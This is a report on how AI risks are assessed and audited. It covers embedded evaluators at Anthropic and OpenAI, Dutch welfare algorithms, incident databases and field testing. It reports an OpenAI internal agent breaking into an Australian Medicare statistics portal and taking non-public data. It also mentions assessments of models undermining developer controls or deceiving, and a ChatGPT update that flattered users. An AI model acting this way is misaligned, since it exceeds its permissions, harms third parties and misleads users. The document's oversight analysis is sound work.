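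In preliminary findings in July 2025, the European Commission identified a comparable weakness in the risk assessment by Temu, a shopping platform that came under these rules later. The assessment had relied on general information about the industry instead of details of Temu's own marketplace. After a mystery shopping test, the Commission also concluded that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. Reading the assessment alone would not have revealed how many unsafe toys were for sale. Auditors face the same difficulty because the Act sets no acceptable level for most of these risks, so they can more easily check that a company followed a process than that it reached the right answer.

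### Canada's published assessments

Canada's federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, so a missing one should be easy to notice. In 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University released a register of 303 automated tools that government agencies in Canada had used or tried. By then, federal departments had published only around 20 assessments.

The requirement covers only federal systems that help make administrative decisions about people, and exempts those that departments acquired before April 2020, so the difference of about 280 isn't a count of violations. A translation tool, for example, doesn't need an assessment. But someone who reads only the published assessments will learn about a small part of the government's automation, and may not be able to tell whether a missing tool is exempt or a department never assessed it. The government has since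 published its own register of more than 400 AI systems, which should make this easier to investigate.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

All these readers depend on what an organisation chooses or is required to publish. Two leading AI companies recently began letting outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

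Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, but it decides which information belongs in those categories.

METR had less freedom in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. Still, a reviewer who sees only a company's argument can find gaps in the reasoning but can't discover evidence the company left out.

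METR had more access and reviewed another part of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the removals and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed.

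A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about these removals. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the missing information either. She broadly agreed with METR's findings, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. She also accepted that the removals make the work hard for others to verify.

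### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced a more limited programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Each of its four assessors has a particular task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any removals |
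| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning; a test of its monitoring is also planned | Versions of the model from that run, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | Results for released models only |
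| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Researchers use Goodfire's own tools | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI limits what its assessors can publish. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can publish what an employee tells them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

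Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those on unreleased models. The committee can therefore act on problems that aren't made public, but the public won't know whether the committee should have acted.

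Several safety researchers think the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the tasks are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She added that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people beyond an approved list and that it expects to expand the programme. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

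### Whether societal harm is in scope

OpenAI's programme focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's published work at Anthropic concerns misalignment and automated research. Both could prevent very large harms to society, but neither covers discrimination, working conditions or environmental costs. Transluce comes closest to covering such harms when it examines tests for manipulation. Those tests assess a model's behaviour but don't measure how many people it misleads or what happens to them afterwards.

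*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a similar focus. It proposes continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The assessments would start with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, limits on what those agents can do, and alignment, because the risks in these areas depend on internal systems that outsiders can't test through a public product. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to how much a company pays its data labellers, which outsiders also can't learn by testing the product.

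Access alone won't make the results reliable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who co-authored the study of social impact reporting, said that inconsistent methods make evaluation results hard to compare, and that testing only a model may miss the effects of the software around it.

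The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law resembles California's and New York's, which mainly address catastrophic risks through published safety frameworks and incident reports. Its auditors will therefore probably examine risks such as weapons and loss of control, and leave problems such as biased hiring tools to other laws.

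### Why dividing the work is not enough

One could argue that none of these documents has to cover everything. Developers would report on catastrophic risks and their own operations, academics and other third parties would study social harms, and readers could combine the results. This works fairly well for bias in a popular chatbot, because anyone with access can send it thousands of prompts and compare the answers. Third parties have often done so in more detail than the developer.

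Testing a model from outside works badly when the evidence exists only inside the company. An outside researcher can't find out by prompting a model how many people labelled its training data, in which countries or for what pay. Estimating energy use similarly requires knowing how much computing the developer used and where. Assessors embedded in the company might be able to see such records, but their current tasks don't include looking for them.

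Third parties also choose what to study. They evaluate American models most and Chinese models next, probably because these are the most popular. A model that serves speakers of a less widely used language may get no outside evaluation, even if a government office relies on it.

Even complete reports from developers and outside researchers would leave some connections between operational and societal risks untested. Anthropic can measure how often its cyber filter blocks harmless requests, and an outside researcher could study which users lose access as a result, but someone has to combine the two findings before deciding how strict the filter should be. The reports would also lack evidence from the organizations that deploy AI systems. A benefits office cannot learn from a developer's safety tests or an academic study of stereotypes how many eligible people its own system will wrongly refuse.

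Reuel and colleagues recommend that governments require developers to disclose more, protect people who report problems in good faith, and fund independent evaluators. The fall in environmental reporting is a strong argument for a legal duty to disclose, because developers had shown they could provide the figures and then stopped. The researchers also warn that new duties could encourage superficial compliance and burden small developers most. New York's experience suggests that a duty to publish also needs an authority that actively checks compliance, since the city relied on complaints and received only two in two years.

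## What happened when systems were deployed

An assessment made before launch is a prediction, and most of the evidence for or against it comes from the system's use. Three public cases allow a comparison. The Dutch tax office used risk scores to choose which parents' childcare benefits to check. Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model that picked welfare applications for investigation. In Australia, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a government website holding statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

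| | Dutch childcare benefits | Amsterdam's Smart Check | Medicare data portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did anyone assess beforehand? | Little about the effect on families | Privacy, human rights, security and bias | The agent was for internal use, which most pre-release assessments don't cover |
| Did the system fail? | It mostly worked as designed | It missed its own goals in a live pilot | Yes, it obtained non-public data without permission |
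| Who suffered? | Tens of thousands of families | Applicants wrongly picked for investigation | No known individuals, but the government and public trust |
| Which link did people miss? | From a risk score to a ruinous debt | From old test data to new applicants | From a failure inside a company to the public body it affected |
| What could an integrated assessment have caught? | The use of nationality and the harsh repayment rule | A badly set threshold and the lack of a comparison group | Slow detection and the lack of a reporting route |

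### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it scored applications for risk using a model trained on past cases. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why an application had scored highly. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

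Most of the harm from a high score came from what officials did next. They could stop a family's payments during a review. If a parent couldn't document part of their own contribution to the childcare bill, the office often reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove a €500 payment could therefore owe the full €10,000. Officials also classed many parents as fraudulent or grossly negligent, which barred them from a normal repayment plan. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, many of whom had debts they could not repay, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

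The country's data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Otherwise the system largely worked as its makers intended, finding applications likely to contain mistakes. Officials believed the law required full repayment, and the highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019. The system caused harm on a very large scale without failing at its intended task. A more accurate model would have found more parents with small mistakes, and the repayment rule would have ruined them too.

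Not every debt can be blamed on the model. Officials also investigated some families as a group, including hundreds who had used the same childminding agency, because they suspected the agency of fraud.

An integrated assessment could realistically have caught two things. A lawyer reading the list of inputs would have noticed nationality. And if the assessors had traced the effects of a high score through to the family's finances, they would have had to consider what happens to a parent who makes a small mistake. The model's developers could not have changed the repayment rule, though, and the people who could were slow to act on the warnings they had. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised how the office had treated the childminding families, and a lawyer inside the tax office advised compensating them. An assessment with the same findings might also have been set aside.

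### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more checking. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, a security scan, an ethical guide and the IAMA, a human rights assessment for algorithms that the Dutch government published in 2021. The city also planned for people to check the model's advice. One employee would decide whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

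The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as income, assets and housing situation, but not gender, ethnicity or nationality. It flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56. Wrong flags matter because investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

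The journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* obtained the model's code and worked with the city to analyse its results. For the original model, they compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
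| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom it flagged anyway | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that unjustified investigations would fall evenly on each group.

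That choice widens the gap between the groups on the last measure. Suppose the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 17.68% to 13.70% and kept all the correct flags. About 28% of the flags against them would then have been wrong, compared with 39.60% for Dutch applicants, so the gap would have grown from about 6 percentage points to about 12. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how many applications need investigation. That slightly overstates the case for any particular pair of measures, but an imperfect model can't equalise all of them at once.

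The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

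To correct the model, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had needed investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew.

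### What the live pilot found

In 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on all incoming applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The bias by nationality had reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would drop the project.

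The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that need investigation and 25% of those that don't:

| Out of 1,000 applications | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
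|---|---|---|---|
| 500 need investigation | 350 | 125 | 26% |
| 70 need investigation | 49 | about 233 | 83% |

The model tells the applications apart equally well in both rows, but the second row includes far more innocent people who could be flagged. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the excess by raising the threshold. An assessor who compared the training data with ordinary applications could have predicted this problem before the pilot.

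Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. The pilot lasted a few months, so the numbers for some groups were small, and chance may account for part of the reversal. There is more uncertainty because the city, which ran the journalists' tests on its own computers for privacy reasons, could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. An assessment on paper probably could not have predicted the reversal.

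The model replaced the caseworkers' screening completely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. An assessor could have improved the pilot by having the city send a random half of the applications to caseworkers. The city could then have measured whether women did worse under the model than under the old process, which already disadvantaged them.

Still, this is the only one of the three cases in which checks led the organisation to stop. The city found most of the problems itself, but only after a few months, when the model had already wrongly flagged people. The public record is less satisfactory because the Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, doesn't give the results. It marks the model as out of use but still lists its expected advantages, including more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations.

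Rotterdam, which had a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* argues that the city could have identified the model's biases before using it by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. This is plausible for a category that clearly singles out migrant mothers. Such an examination would have helped less in Amsterdam, where the developers had already left out the most obvious categories and the bias changed direction between tests.

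### The Medicare data portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

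The direct damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information, or deleted any data. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said when he made the breach public that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage.

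The delay in telling anyone caused much of the anger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
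| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. It apologised for the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government was also slow, but by days rather than months. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious cyberattacks but not for a new kind of incident like this one. Officials did not consider the breach's wider consequences early because they were unsure how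 unusual it was.

Those consequences were much larger than the technical damage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to create a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent harmful conduct by its own model.

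An assessor at OpenAI could hardly have predicted that an agent would break into this particular portal, but the general scenario was easier to foresee, because an agent with a research task and internet access will eventually come across data it isn't allowed to have. An STPA looks for missing feedback as well as unsafe actions, so it would have led the analyst to consider how staff would learn that the agent had accessed such data, and how they would tell the website's owner. But an analyst who listed only losses to the company, as Mylius did, could recommend better monitoring and still leave out a duty to warn anyone outside the company.

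Services Australia also had a role, since an ordinary security test might have found the weakness in its portal whether or not the attacker was an AI. OpenAI had not released the agent as a product, so an assessment done only before release would have come too late.

### What a case can and cannot prove

Each of these cases proves that a system can lead to harm in a particular way. The childcare scandal, for example, showed that a risk score can push families into debt through a rule that has nothing to do with the software. One well-documented example is enough for an assessor to add that kind of harm, and how it came about, to a hazard analysis.

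A case can't show how common the route is. Journalists and parliaments investigate systems because something seems to have gone wrong, so a collection of famous cases would look alarming even if most welfare models did little harm, and could look reassuring if most of the harm went unnoticed. Lighthouse has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries and found evidence of discrimination, but it chose which algorithms to investigate, so they are not a random sample of public-sector AI.

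It is harder still to show that an assessment would have prevented the harm. Anyone analysing the childcare scandal today knows where to look, but an assessor in 2013 would have had a long list of possible problems, most of which never happened. The assessor would also have needed someone to act on the right one. Amsterdam provides better evidence because the city recorded its expectations before the pilot and then compared them with the results. Even there, the assessments on paper had supported going ahead, and the city changed its decision because of the pilot.

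To learn what assessments prevent, researchers would need to compare similar systems that were and were not assessed, including systems that never made the news. Successful prevention is hard to see. If the tax office had dropped its repayment rule in 2013 after reading a good assessment, researchers would have had no scandal to study.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its incident numbering passed 1,000 in 2025. The OECD's AI incident monitor automatically gathers news stories from around the world. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes cases from the AI Incident Database and adds information about each, such as the type of risk. It uses a language model to rate the severity of different harms, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to civil rights, on a common scale.

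An assessor can use such a database to find routes to harm that the team has overlooked. Someone assessing a hiring tool could read what went wrong with earlier ones, starting with the cases rated most severe. Like any common scale, the severity ratings depend on value judgements, and they cover only the known harm from each event. The Medicare breach would probably get low ratings for injury and financial loss, even though it led to plans for a new regulator.

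Counts of entries are much less useful than the individual cases. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that most entries are news events, generally focused on misuse, so counting them gives only approximate frequencies of such events. One entry can cover a single bad answer from a chatbot or years of harm to thousands of families. A rise in the total may mean more harm, more AI in use or more journalists interested in it.

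The databases also don't record how many systems are in use, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them alone. A hiring tool with 20 incidents can have a lower rate than one with 5. If 10,000 companies use the first tool and 100 use the second, the first has one incident for every 500 companies and the second has one for every 20.

Harms that build up slowly, such as a neighbourhood's loss of trust in the welfare office, are especially likely to be missing from the record because they don't happen on a particular day. Discrimination can also go unrecorded for years if each person sees only their own rejection.

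The definition of an incident also matters. In July 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex went down for users in several countries. According to the monitor's entry, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, the outage did not in itself cause harm as the OECD defines it. That is reasonable for most users, who could wait, but a clinic or benefits office that relied on the service might have had to turn people away. An assessor who searched the database only for recorded harms could miss the outage.

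### Field testing

Waiting for incidents means that people get hurt first. Field testing lets ordinary people use a system under observation before, or in the early stages of, wider release. The best-known programme is ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which the US standards agency NIST launched in 2024. It tests an application at three levels:

- model testing, in which evaluators check whether the application can do what its developers claim
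- red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- field testing, in which ordinary people use it as they normally would

Reva Schwartz, who led the programme at NIST, later made a broader case for this approach with colleagues from several organisations. Their paper, *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term results of using it (second-order effects). Standard benchmarks measure first-order effects, such as how often a system answers correctly. They usually consist of single questions with fixed formats, so evaluators learn little about how people interpret an answer or what they do with it. Red teaming can find failures that benchmarks miss, and field testing can then show how often these occur in regular use.

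A hypothetical chatbot tells people whether they qualify for benefits. In model testing, it answers 96% of 500 standard questions correctly. Red teamers then find that it wrongly discourages people who mention a former partner's income. To find out whether this matters, the evaluators ask 300 members of the public to use the chatbot. Thirty of them mention a former partner, and 12 of those give up on a benefit they could have claimed. The evaluators can now estimate that the flaw would affect about 4% of users, and they know that it mostly affects separated people.

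NIST's first pilot, ARIA 0.1, was meant mainly to try out the testing process. It gave chatbots low-stakes tasks that stand in for more serious ones: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and giving travel information. A chatbot that keeps a plot twist secret, for example, has to protect information from people who keep asking for it. NIST also proposed a set of measures, the Contextual Robustness Index, for judging whether an application works as intended in its real setting. A pilot with such low-stakes tasks can show whether the three levels are practical to run together, but good results on those tasks don't establish that a chatbot will treat benefit claimants fairly.

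*Reality Check* argues that field tests would reveal more about second-order effects than benchmarks do, but it is a position paper, and this claim also needs testing. Amsterdam's experience offers some support. The city's checks on past applications suggested that its model had become fairer, but the results of the live pilot contradicted them. That was only one model, though, and the pilot put real applicants at risk of unjustified investigations. NIST's volunteers risk very little, which makes the test safer but less realistic. Someone about to lose their rent money may trust a chatbot's answer more, or argue with it longer. A trial of a few weeks will also miss effects that take years to appear.

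### Pooling reports from individuals

Dai and colleagues propose a way to monitor AI systems after release. Anyone affected by a system could report a bad experience with it. An organisation would pool the reports over time, look for patterns, and act when a pattern met a condition such as an unusually high rate of complaints from one group. They knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

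Their main model is the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report proves little because people fall ill for many reasons, so monitors look for problems that occur unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors noticed early that some patients developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Researchers later analysed the pooled reports and found the extra risk mostly among younger men.

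The US consumer finance bureau also collects complaints, but it passes each one to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from such patterns. Many of the Dutch parents objected or went to court, but officials and judges likewise handled each case as a separate dispute about paperwork. Pooling the objections might have revealed much earlier how many families owed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

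Social media sometimes does this job informally, but unlike a formal system, it depends on whether posts about a problem are entertaining enough to spread. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update within about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts drew no comparably quick public response. Dai and colleagues suggest that this problem was harder to fix, and that individual stories on Reddit were less persuasive evidence of a general fault than many similar posts on Twitter.

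Pooled reports are a better guide than news stories to how often problems occur, because they all concern one system and the organisation may know how many people use it. But they can mislead when some groups are more likely than others to report a problem. Suppose the invented benefits office, with 7,000 eligible applicants in group A and 2,000 in group B, receives 60 reports from each group. That is 0.86% of group A and 3% of group B, so group B appears to have problems 3.5 times as often. If people in group B are twice as likely to report a problem when they have one, the true ratio is only 1.75. If they are half as likely, it is 7. Analysts can assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ, or check a sample of people who didn't complain.

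Some harms will never be reported. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't complain about it, and no member of the public could have reported the Medicare breach. Reporting works best when people can recognise that something went wrong and connect it to the system.

Who collects the reports also matters. A developer can match complaints to a software update and withdraw the update the same day, but it can also ignore the complaints. An outside body such as a charity or regulator is harder to silence, but it has little information beyond the reports and can't change the system. A hospital or benefits office that uses the system knows the people affected and can change how its staff use it, even when only the developer can repair it.
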